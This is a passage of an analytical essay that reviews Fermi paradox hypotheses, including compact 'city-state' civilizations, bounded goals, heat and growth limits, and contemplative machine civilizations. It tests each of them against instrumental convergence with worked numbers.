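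*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint posted in July, gives undetectability a larger role. It treats the paradox as a problem about our ability to detect extraterrestrial intelligence, sets up a logical framework for stating it, and proposes that advanced civilizations have undergone "a kind of unconstrained transcension". Smart's transcension is constrained because development forces every civilization along the same path, so he can predict where and when signals should stop. If removing the constraint leaves civilizations free to go elsewhere or stay behind, the silence again depends on what all of them choose. If advanced civilizations are undetectable by definition, a search that finds nothing can't be evidence that they exist.

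## Compact civilizations that have enough or turn to simulated worlds

A civilization might stay small without entering a black hole by settling around one star, using what is there very well, and never wanting the rest of the Galaxy. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, calls this the "city-state" model. Its opposite is the "empire-state", which spreads from star to star for as long as physics allows. A city-state cares more about computing efficiently than about growing. It may bring home material from a few neighbouring systems, but it doesn't settle them. It also sends out small probes to watch the Galaxy, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad.

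People who expect civilizations to stay compact give three reasons, often without distinguishing them. A civilization may already have enough, distance may slow its thinking, or its colonies may become rivals. Whether a civilization has enough depends on what it wants, but delay and rivalry could be problems for agents with almost any goal.

### Cold places at the edge of the Galaxy

The city-state model grew out of Ćirković and Bradbury's (2006) *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which suggests that advanced civilizations move to the outskirts of the Milky Way, where starlight is weak and computers can run colder. The reasoning resembles that of the aestivation hypothesis, but the civilization moves to a colder place instead of waiting for a colder time. In the outermost regions, moving four times as far from the centre halves a civilization's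 temperature, so it can erase twice as many bits with each joule. Matter also becomes scarcer, which limits how far out it is worth going. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect most advanced civilizations to live in a ring around the edge of the Galaxy.

Bennett and colleagues' objection to aestivation applies here too, but even if cold surroundings help as much as proposed, a civilization would still benefit from more matter. Cooling a computer from room temperature to the 2.7 kelvin of the background radiation multiplies the number of bits it can erase per joule by about 110. Having 110 stars instead of one multiplies the total number of erasures by the same amount, and doing both would multiply it by about 12,000.

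A civilization would also struggle to be both cold and compact. If it uses a star's whole output, it has to radiate all that energy away as heat, and cold surfaces radiate very little. For a star like the Sun, a sphere at room temperature needs a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light crosses it in half an hour. At 10 kelvin, the sphere has to be 900 times as wide, and light takes 18 days to cross it. A civilization can stay both cold and compact only by using much less power.

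Ćirković argues that a truly efficient civilization would be almost invisible, because any light that escapes is wasted, like the light street lamps cast into the night sky. This is true of lamps and radio beams but not of waste heat, which no computer can avoid for long. Ćirković and Bradbury accept that astronomers should be able to detect this heat in the infrared unless a civilization has worked hard to hide it. They recommend looking for large structures around the edges of nearby spiral galaxies. Such a search could help distinguish compact civilizations from an empty universe, which would have no such structures. Their other prediction, that searches for radio messages will keep failing, doesn't help because it would also hold in an empty universe.

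The last of Ćirković and Bradbury's eight assumptions, which they call the most controversial, is that civilizations will tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, however much their biology and culture differ. They defend it by arguing that a civilization devoted to pleasure and one devoted to great achievements would both seek the greatest possible computing capacity and efficiency. This is an argument from instrumental convergence, and it undermines their conclusion. Efficiency is the amount of computing per joule, but capacity also depends on the number of joules, so a civilization that wants the greatest possible capacity has a reason to collect stars.

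### Whether the motive to expand ends with biology

Ćirković argues separately that advanced civilizations will not want to expand. Living things spread into every available niche because natural selection favoured those that did. A civilization of machines, or of minds copied from brains into computers, has no genes to pass on and no competing species to crowd out. He concludes that most of the motivation for building an empire disappears, and finds it odd that people who explain human conquest by evolution expect conquest to continue after natural selection has stopped.

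Such a civilization also would not have to leave when its star grew old. Fusion releases less than one percent of a star's mass as energy, and Ćirković points out that the gravity of the burnt-out remnant could supply at least ten times more. Converting a tenth of the Sun's mass into energy would maintain the Sun's present output for about 1.5 trillion years.

These are good replies to the claim that aliens must expand because life always does. But the case for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an inherited urge to expand. A machine that calculates digits of pi has a reason to acquire energy even though it never had genes to pass on. A trillion years of sunlight is plenty for a civilization with fixed needs, but not for one whose goal is to keep calculating more digits.

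Ćirković also appeals to history, where city-states have far outnumbered empires, of which he counts at most two dozen. He admits that this is among his weakest arguments. It also illustrates the non-exclusivity problem, because a single expanding power, Macedon, brought most of the Greek cities under its control. In a later review, Ćirković criticizes a similar weakness in the work of Newman and Sagan. He finds their 1981 conclusion that the answer to Fermi's question "depends powerfully on the politics and ethics of advanced societies" deeply unsatisfactory. The same complaint applies to the idea that a city-state stays small because it is content.

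### Retreat into simulated worlds

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006) that aliens "just get addicted to computer games". Evolution made us seek signs of reproductive success, such as sweet food and attractive partners, rather than reproductive success itself. Technology can supply these signs without the success, usually with less effort. For example, filming a story about colonizing the Galaxy is much easier than colonizing it. Miller thinks every technological species faces this "Great Temptation", and that most give in and slowly die out as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

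As evidence, Miller notes that the top patent recipients in 2005 were mostly firms like IBM, Canon and Sony, not Boeing or Toyota. This is weak support, since rockets need electronics as much as games do.

Miller also raises the best objection. Some lineages may resist the temptation because of inherited differences in personality, and their descendants will value self-control, hard work and large families. If one person in a million resists and this group doubles every 50 years, it will be as large as the original population within a thousand years. The temptation might therefore delay expansion, but the people who inherit the planet would be those most likely to attempt it. A species that dies out from neglecting its children is also weak evidence about instrumental convergence, which concerns agents that pursue their goals competently.

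*Transhumanism in a cosmic perspective* (Larrey and Puleio, 2022) proposes that whole civilizations deliberately and permanently retreat into simulations by copying their minds, perhaps only a few centuries after learning to travel between the stars. Larrey and Puleio call this "virtual escapism" and present it as a variant of Smart's transcension hypothesis. They describe the silence of the sky as "the imperceptible hum of the computers" in which the aliens live.

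Those computers still need energy, repairs and protection, and the inhabitants need more matter if they want more minds, richer worlds or a longer future. Moving into computers also makes expansion easier. Larrey and Puleio cite Bostrom's point that uploaded minds could travel at the speed of light as patterns of information, which would be a convenient way to colonize space. Larrey and Puleio also expect a civilization at this stage to use all the energy of its star and to be close to using all the energy of its galaxy, which would be hard to miss. A retreat into simulated worlds therefore explains the silence only if the inhabitants want a limited amount of simulation.

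### A goal with a ceiling

A simple example of a bounded goal, one whose value approaches a ceiling, is

*V*(*r*) = 1 − e^(−*r*)

where *r* is the amount of resources and *V* is how well they serve the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. One unit gives a value of 0.63, and five units give 0.993. A civilization with ten units is already at 0.999955, so ten more units would add only about 0.000045. It seems to have every reason to stay home.

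But the civilization also has to survive to enjoy what it has. Suppose its chance of surviving is 0.99 and it gets nothing if it dies. The expected value of a choice is then the chance of survival multiplied by *V*. The table compares the bounded goal with one that has no ceiling, where twenty units are twice as good as ten.

| Choice | Chance of survival | Expected value, bounded goal | Expected value, no ceiling |
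|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home with 10 units | 0.99 | 0.98996 | 9.90 |
| Expand to 20 units, no safer | 0.99 | 0.99000 | 19.80 |
| Expand to 20 units and become safer | 0.999 | 0.99900 | 19.98 |
| The same, with a 1% risk of creating a ruinous rival | 0.98901 | 0.98901 | 19.78 |

If expanding raises the chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.999, the extra safety is worth about 0.009, some 200 times as much as the extra resources. If expanding also carries a one percent risk of creating a rival that ruins the civilization, staying home is better by about 0.001. Expanding stops being worthwhile when that risk exceeds about 0.9 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the goal with no ceiling.

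Whether a civilization with a bounded goal expands therefore depends almost entirely on safety. Two civilizations with the same modest goal could make opposite choices if one mainly feared disasters at home and the other mainly feared its own colonies.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilizations with bounded goals may be common, because the resources near home could eventually satisfy those goals. But they call staying home risky, since more expansive civilizations may be around.

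### Distant matter as insurance

In an online discussion in 2013, one participant went further and argued that even an agent content with its own planet would want control elsewhere. The agent can't be certain that it has understood its own goal. A discovery in physics might reveal that something it cares about depends on the rest of the universe, and it would then be better off if it already controlled the rest. In the meantime, the extra matter would help it to plan, as Bostrom also argued. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about stripping regions that an agent does not care about points the same way.)

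Even a small doubt about its goal can make extra resources noticeably more valuable to a civilization. Suppose the civilization in the table thinks there is a one percent chance that it has misjudged its goal and that approaching the ceiling takes a hundred times as many resources. If it has misjudged, going from ten units to twenty adds 0.086 to the value. Averaged over its uncertainty, the extra ten units are worth about 0.0009, which is 19 times their value without the doubt but still much less than the gain in safety.

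This is a strong argument for some expansion, but a weaker one for filling the Galaxy. Once a civilization's chance of survival reaches 0.999, further precautions can add at most 0.001. A few copies of everything important, stored around nearby stars, might protect it from almost any accident without being visible from Earth. To resist conquest, however, it may need resources comparable to the attacker's. How far a contented civilization spreads may therefore depend on whether it expects enemies.

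Doubt about its goal can also give the civilization a reason for restraint, since it might take wild planets apart and then discover that it valued them. To keep its options open, it could guard distant matter without changing it. It would still be expanding, but not visibly.

The best answer to the insurance argument is a goal that forbids interference. Ćirković argues that settlers could hardly avoid destroying any life they found. He notes that NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a remote chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. A city-state avoids this problem if its small probes are clean. But this concern applies only to living worlds, so a civilization would need a broader rule to leave lifeless ones alone.

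The effect of a rule against interference depends on how it is worded. A civilization whose rule is "we must not interfere" will not break it to become safer. But if its goal is that the Galaxy should stay wild, it has a reason to stop everyone else from interfering, as a government hires rangers to protect a nature reserve, and it would have to do so throughout the Galaxy. Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that policing the Galaxy could ever be worth the energy and time involved, but they are considering civilizations that want to compute, not ones devoted to preserving the Galaxy.

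Only a rule about its own conduct reliably keeps a civilization at home, and such a rule is a very specific thing to want. Like the contemplative people of Vega, a civilization with this rule is a weak counterexample to instrumental convergence, and a Galaxy full of such civilizations would look empty.

### How distance slows thought

A signal travelling at the speed of light, *c*, takes up to 2*R*/*c* to cross a spherical computer of radius *R*. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, explains that this delay matters only relative to the time each part takes for one step of its work. In the human brain, signals between parts take up to 100 milliseconds and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the longest delays last about ten steps.

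A larger mind could keep that ratio by making each part work more slowly. The table shows how long such a mind would take to do what a brain does in one second, if its signals travelled at the speed of light.

| Extent of the mind | Time for a signal to cross | Time to match one second of a brain's activity |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 0.04 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Jupiter | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
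| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| The Milky Way | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
| A supercluster of galaxies | 326 million years | 3.3 billion years |

A mind the size of the Earth could be faster than ours, because nerve signals are much slower than light. But a mind that included the nearest star would be about a billion times slower. The essay *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* observes that a mind can't be "of one mind" if much of it doesn't know the current situation. Financial markets already have a small version of this problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* points out that trading machines now decide so fast that they can't usefully consult similar machines more than a few kilometres away.

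This affects any agent that wants to be a single fast mind, whatever it wants to think about, but it matters much less to a civilization whose work divides into independent parts. Sandberg and colleagues contrast a civilization that creates happiness locally with one that has to update its entire state before taking the next step. The first can run many steps while a signal crosses its territory. Another comment on the LessWrong post adds that expansion should be judged by whether it serves the agent's goals in the long run, not by how long it seems to take from the agent's point of view.

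### Bringing the matter home

Even a civilization that has to think in one place can collect matter from elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much a supercluster could gather before cosmic expansion carries everything else away. They assume the most efficient rocket that physics allows, which turns part of its load into light and uses the light as exhaust. If the load has to reach a speed *v* to overcome the expansion, the share that remains is

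√((1 − *v*/*c*)/(1 + *v*/*c*))

without allowing for braking on arrival. At a tenth of the speed of light, about 90 percent of the load is left. At half the speed of light, 58 percent is left, and at nine tenths, only 23 percent.

If machines were already in place everywhere and started sending matter back today, they could deliver about 12,400 times the mass of the supercluster. When Sandberg and colleagues include the outward journey, assumed to be at the speed of light, the total falls to about 2,700 times the supercluster's mass because the galaxies keep receding while the machines travel. This is 7.7 percent of the mass within reach, and the rockets use up the rest. If diffuse gas and dark matter can't serve as fuel, the yield drops by a further factor of about 100. They still think a civilization could considerably increase its long-term supply of mass.

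Collecting matter within one galaxy is easier because there is no cosmic expansion to overcome. At one percent of the speed of light, material from the nearest star would arrive in about 420 years. To speed up and brake, a perfect rocket would use up about 2 percent of the load, while an engine whose exhaust moved at 3 percent of the speed of light would use up about half.

Signal delay is therefore a reason to concentrate a civilization, but not to limit the matter it collects. It favours one dense centre supplied by simple machines. Ćirković describes something close to this when he lets a city-state fetch resources from its neighbours, but he gives no physical reason why it should stop after a few systems. Acquiring resources would still be a convergent goal, and it would be easier to detect than in many other scenarios. Hauling matter between galaxies would turn a fraction of whole galaxies'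 mass into radiation, and Sandberg and colleagues expect the glow to be very noticeable. Astronomers would therefore have a definite signal to look for, which they would lack if a civilization simply had enough.

### Colonies that become rivals

Slow communication can also divide a civilization. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* uses Magellan's expedition around the world, which was out of touch for three years, to raise the question of how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up. A colony ten light-years away has to wait twenty years for an answer. If its inhabitants think much faster than we do, their society could change a great deal in that time. The home civilization may then have created a second civilization with equal technology and different aims.

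Ćirković adds that an arms race would divert resources from a civilization's real goals, and that a state that maintains large forces for colonization may be tempted to use them against its own citizens.

Fear of rivals weakens the prediction of expansion the most, because agents with almost any goal have a reason not to create an enemy. Survival and resources are both convergent goals, and expanding to gain resources could threaten survival. But the danger has to be large to deter everyone. In the worked example, a one percent risk was enough to keep the civilization with a bounded goal at home, while the one with an unbounded goal would have accepted a risk of 40 percent.

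A civilization could also reduce the risk by sending machines too simple to form aims of their own. Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that an advanced intelligence could separate a thinking part of itself and send it far away, but they make an exception for the simplest probes. They also assume that interstellar travel will always be slow and expensive "for anything larger than nanomachines". These exceptions matter because an expanding civilization at first needs only a small self-replicating machine that mines and stores fuel. The remaining worry is that the machines might change as they copy themselves, or that somebody else might take them over.

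Staying home doesn't prevent rivals either, because it leaves the Galaxy open to other civilizations. These may be more hostile than a civilization's own colonies, which would at least start out with similar values. The fear of colonies is therefore most convincing when a civilization thinks it is alone. Perhaps many civilizations saw no sign of others, concluded that they were alone, and decided not to create their only possible rivals. But they would all have to weigh the risks in nearly the same way.

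Ćirković mentions a suggestion by Parkinson that would remove this requirement. Efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire, so even a civilization willing to take the risk would not get far. They would need forces that could reach the offender before it had spread too widely, which means controlling at least some matter beyond their own systems. Although small at home, they would still be interested in power elsewhere. As with the guards in the aestivation hypothesis, humanity would learn of them when they stopped its probes.

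## Civilizations held back by the limits of growth

Another group of hypotheses holds that civilizations can't keep growing even if they want to, unlike city-states, which stay small because they are content or fear what their colonies might become. In these hypotheses, civilizations that grow fast exhaust what they depend on and collapse, and only slow or steady ones last. If this is true of all civilizations, fast growth is a poor means to most ends.

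### The sustainability solution

In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) object that Hart assumed aliens would fill the Galaxy as people have filled the Earth. They doubt that people can keep expanding this way. The Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so the consumption of its resources can't grow exponentially forever. If other civilizations face the same problem, those that grow fast must slow down or collapse. The Galaxy might then contain slow-growing civilizations that have not reached us yet, along with the remains of fast-growing ones.

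The evidence comes from human societies. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert have not expanded exponentially, while the population of Easter Island fell sharply, probably in part because the islanders depleted their resources. These cases show that both patterns occur, but not that every society must follow one or the other. The restraint of the !Kung San also did not stop other people from settling most of the planet.

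Haqq-Misra and Baum concede that slow-growing civilizations could still colonize space, and that the limit to growth may lie beyond the home planet, so that a civilization could safely grow until it had filled its own planetary system. They also consider a civilization that spreads through the Galaxy quickly and then settles into a sustainable life. They set this possibility aside because nobody has observed such a civilization, but that lack of observations is what they are trying to explain.

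### How long one percent a year can last

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy, and assumed that energy use grows by 1 percent a year. Humanity used about 2.0 × 10¹³ watts in 2024, according to Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶. At a yearly growth rate *g*, the time needed to go from a power *P*₀ to a power *P* is

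*t* = ln(*P*/*P*₀) / ln(1 + *g*)

If humanity's energy use grew by 1 percent a year, it would equal the Sun's total output in about 3,100 years. After another 2,600 years of the same growth, it would equal the output of 250 billion Suns, one for every star in the Galaxy. No civilization could collect that energy in time, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

Suppose a civilization spreads in all directions at a constant speed. Its territory is a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time, so after *t* years it is growing by a fraction 3/*t* a year. That is 1 percent after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000, however fast the ships are. At a tenth of the speed of light, a demand that began at one star's output and rose by 1 percent a year would overtake the supply after about 970 years. The sphere would then contain some 15,000 stars, and this calculation generously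 treats each of them as a Sun. Exponential growth would have to end there. (Once the sphere is wider than the Galaxy's disc is thick, territory grows only as the square of time.)

But limiting the rate of growth does not limit the total. The same civilization could keep spreading at the same speed and cross most of the Galaxy in Hart's 650,000 years, by which time its territory would be growing by less than 0.0005 percent a year. Even a far slower civilization could go from one star to 250 billion in a billion years by doubling its number of stars 38 times, or once every 26 million years. That is about 0.0000026 percent a year, a rate hardly anyone would call unsustainable.

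Past energy use does not show whether future growth will be exponential or linear. Gurovich finds that world energy use grew by about 2 percent a year between 1965 and 2024, twice Kardashev's figure, but that a straight line fits the data equally well. If humanity kept adding the same number of watts each year, it would need 1.6 million billion years to match the Sun's output. Gurovich concludes that swarms of collectors around stars are unlikely ever to exist. This seems too strong, because sixty years of data from one planet are weak evidence about self-copying machines in space. Armstrong and Sandberg's factories on Mercury would raise energy use above both curves within decades.

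### Waste heat on a planet

Growth reaches the limits of a planet much sooner than those of a galaxy. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner used this fact, among others, to predict when growth would have to stop. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) redid his calculations with data on energy use since 1850. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) extended the argument to other Earth-like planets.

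A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If a planet at temperature *T*₀ absorbs *F* watts of sunlight per square metre and its inhabitants add *Q* watts of heat, it warms by

Δ*T* = *T*₀ [(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1]

For the Earth, *T*₀ is 288 kelvin and *F* is about 238 watts. Today's *Q* is 0.04 watts, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. The table shows how long growth from the present level would take to reach more serious thresholds if the energy came from sources that add heat to the surface, such as nuclear power.

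| Warming from waste heat alone | Power used | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K, perhaps enough for ecosystems to collapse worldwide | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 630 | 320 |
| 12 K, too hot for mammals across much of the planet | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 700 | 350 |
| 42 K, when the planet may start losing its water | 9 × 10¹⁶ W | 850 | 430 |

Better engineering only delays these dates. If a civilization cut its waste heat to a tenth, it would gain about 230 years at 1 percent growth. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's figures, this reduces the heating to about 30 percent of what it would otherwise be at best, which adds another 120 years.

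The heat limit is the best physical argument in the group because it applies to anyone who lives on a planet with liquid water, whatever they want. However, it limits only the energy they use on the planet. Balbi and Lingam list expansion into space as one possible response, alongside slower growth and collapse. If a civilization wants more energy than its planet can tolerate, the limit gives it a further reason to expand by moving its industry off the planet, since machines in orbit don't need liquid water.

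Von Hoerner's own forecasts also show the risk of extrapolation. He calculated that the human population would become infinite in 2026 if its growth kept accelerating as it had. Instead, fertility fell as living conditions and education improved, and most projections now show the population levelling off. Growth slowed without a global collapse or anyone deciding to slow it.

### Burnout and awakening

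Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give a more specific mechanism for collapse. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use rise faster than population. Each is roughly proportional to *N*^β, where *N* is the number of inhabitants and β is about 1.2 for some of these measures. A city that doubles in size therefore produces about 2.3 times as much of them. Bettencourt and colleagues model its growth as

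d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^β − *bN*

The first term is what the city has available for growth, and the second is what it needs to maintain its inhabitants. When β is greater than 1, a large enough city would grow ever faster and reach an infinite population in finite time. No real city can do this, so it must collapse or find an innovation that resets the equation. But the next crisis comes sooner, because the time between resets is proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1).

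Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole world into one such city. Eventually crises would come faster than a civilization could innovate, and it would "burn out" unless it had a "homeostatic awakening", in which it sees the danger and puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. Its cosmic expansion would stop in either case. Their examples of small awakenings are the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the reduction of nuclear arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling.

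With β at 1.2, the time between crises shrinks slowly, since a population has to grow 32-fold to halve it. If humanity grew from 8 billion to 10 billion and then levelled off, the interval would shrink by less than 5 percent. Wong and Bartlett think that β may rise as machines interact more with one another, and at a β of 2 every doubling of the population would halve the interval. They calculate that a civilization with a β below 2 could in theory survive forever if it never missed a reset. This seems to assume that each cycle adds a similar number of people. If each cycle multiplied the population by the same factor, any β above 1 would lead to infinitely many crises within a finite time.

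Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object to the step from cities to civilizations in their published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*. They note that crime in Indian cities has an average β of 0.87, so even cities don't all follow the pattern. Wong and Bartlett cite abandoned cities such as Angkor and Babylon, but Jackson and Criado-Perez regard these as local collapses after which other societies took over the people, skills and resources. Civilizations can also learn from one another's crises. Jackson and Criado-Perez claim only that some civilizations might manage their growth, not that most would, but this is enough to revive the Fermi paradox. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that their hypothesis has no evidence yet beyond its basis in these general patterns.

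### Sustainable civilizations can still multiply

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* that accounts of this kind confuse growth within a civilization with the spread of civilizations. A colony can keep its population and energy use constant forever and still found other colonies. Early human bands spread out of Africa in much the same way. The number of bands could increase as long as there was empty land, whether or not each band lived sustainably.

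To show how little growth this takes, Wright and colleagues imagine ships that travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as our planetary probes, and can go no farther than 33 light-years. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves. A typical voyage takes about 100,000 years. Meanwhile, the stars drift past one another at speeds similar to the ships'. This mixing carries the colonies to new neighbours, and settlements fill the Galaxy within a billion years.

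The energy needed is trivial. Getting a 10,000-tonne ship up to that speed and stopping it again takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, which humanity now uses in seven and a half minutes. If the engines wasted 99 percent of their energy, a civilization would need half a day's worth of humanity's present use once in 10,000 years.

Sustainability even helps a civilization expand, because a long-lived colony has time to launch many ships. A civilization also doesn't need crowding as a motive. Ships could never carry away enough people to relieve it, and Europeans did not first settle the Americas because Europe was full. Collapse wouldn't stop expansion either once there are colonies, because distant colonies can't share a single economy whose failure would ruin them all. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, also doubts that a collapse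 could spread through the limited traffic between stars, and adds that self-replicating probes would keep going after their makers had died out.

Mullan worked on this rebuttal before writing the 2018 paper, which still describes the sustainability solution as "a compelling possibility". Mullan and Haqq-Misra grant that a civilization without population growth could settle the Galaxy at any pace it liked. They cite Newman and Sagan's estimate that this might take 10 billion years, and models in which colonies that have stopped expanding block the others. But Newman and Sagan's model assumes that stars don't move, and Wright and colleagues get a much shorter estimate by including stellar motion.

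The defenders have a better answer if every civilization reaches the heat limit before it can build starships. There would then be no colonies to outlive the collapse, and the limit would apply everywhere because the physics is the same. The survivors would be those that learned to curb their growth, and the same habits might also discourage them from building starships. Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, expects them to run steady or shrinking economies and to be too busy looking after their planets to do anything spectacular.

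This answers part of the rebuttal, but the timing has to be right for nearly every civilization. Wiley guesses that self-replicating probes become feasible 200 to 500 years after a civilization begins its technological rise, which would often be before the heat becomes dangerous. A civilization that stabilizes in time could launch a ship at any point in its later history. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), Haqq-Misra and other colleagues suggest that energy use and spatial expansion may not be closely linked. That weakens the original argument, because a civilization that can spread without using much more energy doesn't need to stop spreading when its energy use stops growing.

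### Restraint, failure and selection

The growth equation for cities describes what happens when many people interact, and it contains no goals. A crowd can overshoot its resources even if nobody in it wants to. Instrumental convergence, however, is a claim about what agents have reason to do. Whether these accounts count against instrumental convergence depends on why the growth stops.

A civilization may give up fast growth because it sees that fast growth threatens its survival, which is itself a convergent goal. More resources would still be useful to it if it could get them safely, so the usefulness claim stands. It would also still pursue them, but slowly or away from its planet. If it declines even a ship that uses half a day's energy, the danger of overheating can't be the reason. The reason must be some other danger or a final goal that leaves it nothing to gain. Wong and Bartlett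 write that expansion is no longer "an imperative" for their awakened civilizations, which could mean that it has become imprudent or that nobody wants it any more. Their example of Bhutan, whose government aims at national happiness, partly on Buddhist grounds, suggests a change in final goals.

Civilizations that want growth and fail are no evidence against either claim. They pursue resources until the pursuit ruins them, which looks more like an example of Thorstad's unlimited pursuit than a counterexample. They lack foresight or coordination. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes a different kind of failure, in which technology, and energy use in particular, levels off at a modest ceiling. That could leave civilizations without the means to spread, whatever their goals.

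Selection can make restraint look typical when it isn't. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 young civilizations are bent on growth and 1 percent of them survive, while 90 percent of the 100 restrained ones do. That leaves 9 growth-seeking civilizations and 90 restrained ones. An astronomer who surveyed the survivors would find that 91 percent had no interest in expansion, although 90 percent of the original civilizations did. Resources may have been useful to nearly all of the original 1,000, and most pursued them. The survey would show which goals are safe to pursue on a single planet, but not how common those goals are among capable agents.

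The nine growers are also a problem for explaining the silence, which requires that there be none. Once any of them founds colonies, selection begins to favor expansion instead, because civilizations that send out ships leave more descendants than those that don't. A physical danger reduces the number of growers everywhere, so the non-exclusivity problem is less severe here than for an account based purely on taste, but it remains.

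### What astronomers might find

Wong and Bartlett expect civilizations close to burnout to be the easiest to detect, because they change their planets most violently. If so, astronomers should find a few planets with polluted air or excess heat, but no enclosed stars. Such a finding would distinguish their account from an empty Galaxy, but not from one in which technology cannot advance far. Astronomers would need luck to catch such short-lived signs, as they would with the fading radio signals that Smart predicts.

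The long-lived survivors would be far more numerous but harder to see. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that a civilization whose solar panels reflected as much light as the ground beneath them would barely alter its planet's heat. Haqq-Misra and Baum recommend looking for small probes in our Solar System, since even slow growers might send some. Finding one would show only that somebody had explored. A discovery could more easily refute these accounts than confirm them. If searches for industrial heat from whole galaxies, such as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026), found one clear case, at least one civilization would have got past every limit described here.

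## Machine civilizations that stay home or spread unseen

The heat limit applies to anyone living on a planet with liquid water, but machines could leave such planets. In a 2024 Scientific American article, *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued that any aliens we detect will probably be machines. A biological species may use technology for only a few thousand years before machines overtake it, while the machines could last for billions of years. They would not need water or air, and might prefer zero gravity, where very large structures are easier to build.

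Rees and Livio think long-lived machines that are at home in space would barely make the silence harder to explain. Natural selection favoured organisms that competed and spread, but the two expect machines to evolve without it, so that machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". The machines might be leading "quiet, contemplative lives".

### Motives that evolution did not supply

This resembles Ćirković's argument that a civilization without genes has lost most of its reasons to build an empire. It removes one motive for expansion but gives no reason to stay home. The claim that machine civilizations "need not" expand is also much too weak to explain the silence, since the explanation fails if even one of them spreads.

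Instrumental convergence does not depend on evolved urges, so it still gives such machines a reason to gather energy. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* applies this reasoning to all aliens, living or artificial. Lane thinks we can know nothing about their ultimate goals but can still expect them to protect themselves and amass resources.

Rees and Livio also treat aggression and expansion together, although a machine could expand into uninhabited star systems without attacking anyone. A peaceful machine that wanted to contemplate for as long as possible could use the hydrogen there. Rees and Livio add that we will not be able to fathom the machines' motives, so we can't count on them to contemplate either. They recommend looking for Dyson spheres, but a civilization that had built one would have taken most of a star's energy output.

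In an online discussion of the article, one commenter questioned whether evolution favours expansion into space. Living things move into places that resemble the ones they leave, and flying to the stars was never adaptive for our ancestors. Evolution may have given us an urge to settle the next valley, but that urge is not much use on a planet with no air or food. Another commenter replied that space is far less hostile to machines, which are already leaving the Solar System. If both are right, machines may be more likely to settle space than the species that built them.

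### Rational planners without a love of prestige

Some machines might stay home because they reason better than their makers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes one such proposal, which the astrophysicist Sergey Popov published in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. Popov suggests that civilizations may delegate more decisions to AI as they grow more complex, and that a rational AI would see little point in settling the Galaxy if the main motives were prestige, romance or something equally irrational. Rudolf Albrecht partly anticipated this in 1988, when he suggested that the technology needed to expand into space could change people's reasons for expanding. He also feared that people would become passengers in systems they had created.

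Popov may well be right about flags and crewed voyages. People have travelled no farther than the Moon, while their probes have visited every planet in the Solar System. But whether a project is irrational depends on what its sponsors want. If a civilization wants glory for its own sake, an AI that serves it faithfully will look for the most efficient way to get it. To cancel the project, the AI would need different goals or would have to persuade its makers to change theirs. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that better reasoning does not guarantee either.

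Prestige was also never central to the argument for expansion. Of Armstrong and Sandberg's five reasons for spreading, only the wish to settle the universe could be romantic. The others, such as protection against disasters, would still matter to a planner without romantic feelings. Popov's proposal therefore leaves the instrumental reasons in place.

### Whether selection returns when machines multiply

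A forum reply to Rees and Livio disputes their premise that machines escape natural selection. Selection needs only inherited variation and something that makes some variants more successful than others. Machines spreading through the Galaxy would have to adapt to different materials and sources of energy. Because no message travels faster than light, distant branches could not keep one another up to date, so they would diverge, and those that copied themselves most would become the most common. The reply concludes that a machine determined not to evolve could not expand at all.

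Selection among colonies does not explain why machines would expand in the first place, because it begins only once colonies exist. It may even give a cautious machine a reason to stay home, since its descendants could have different goals.

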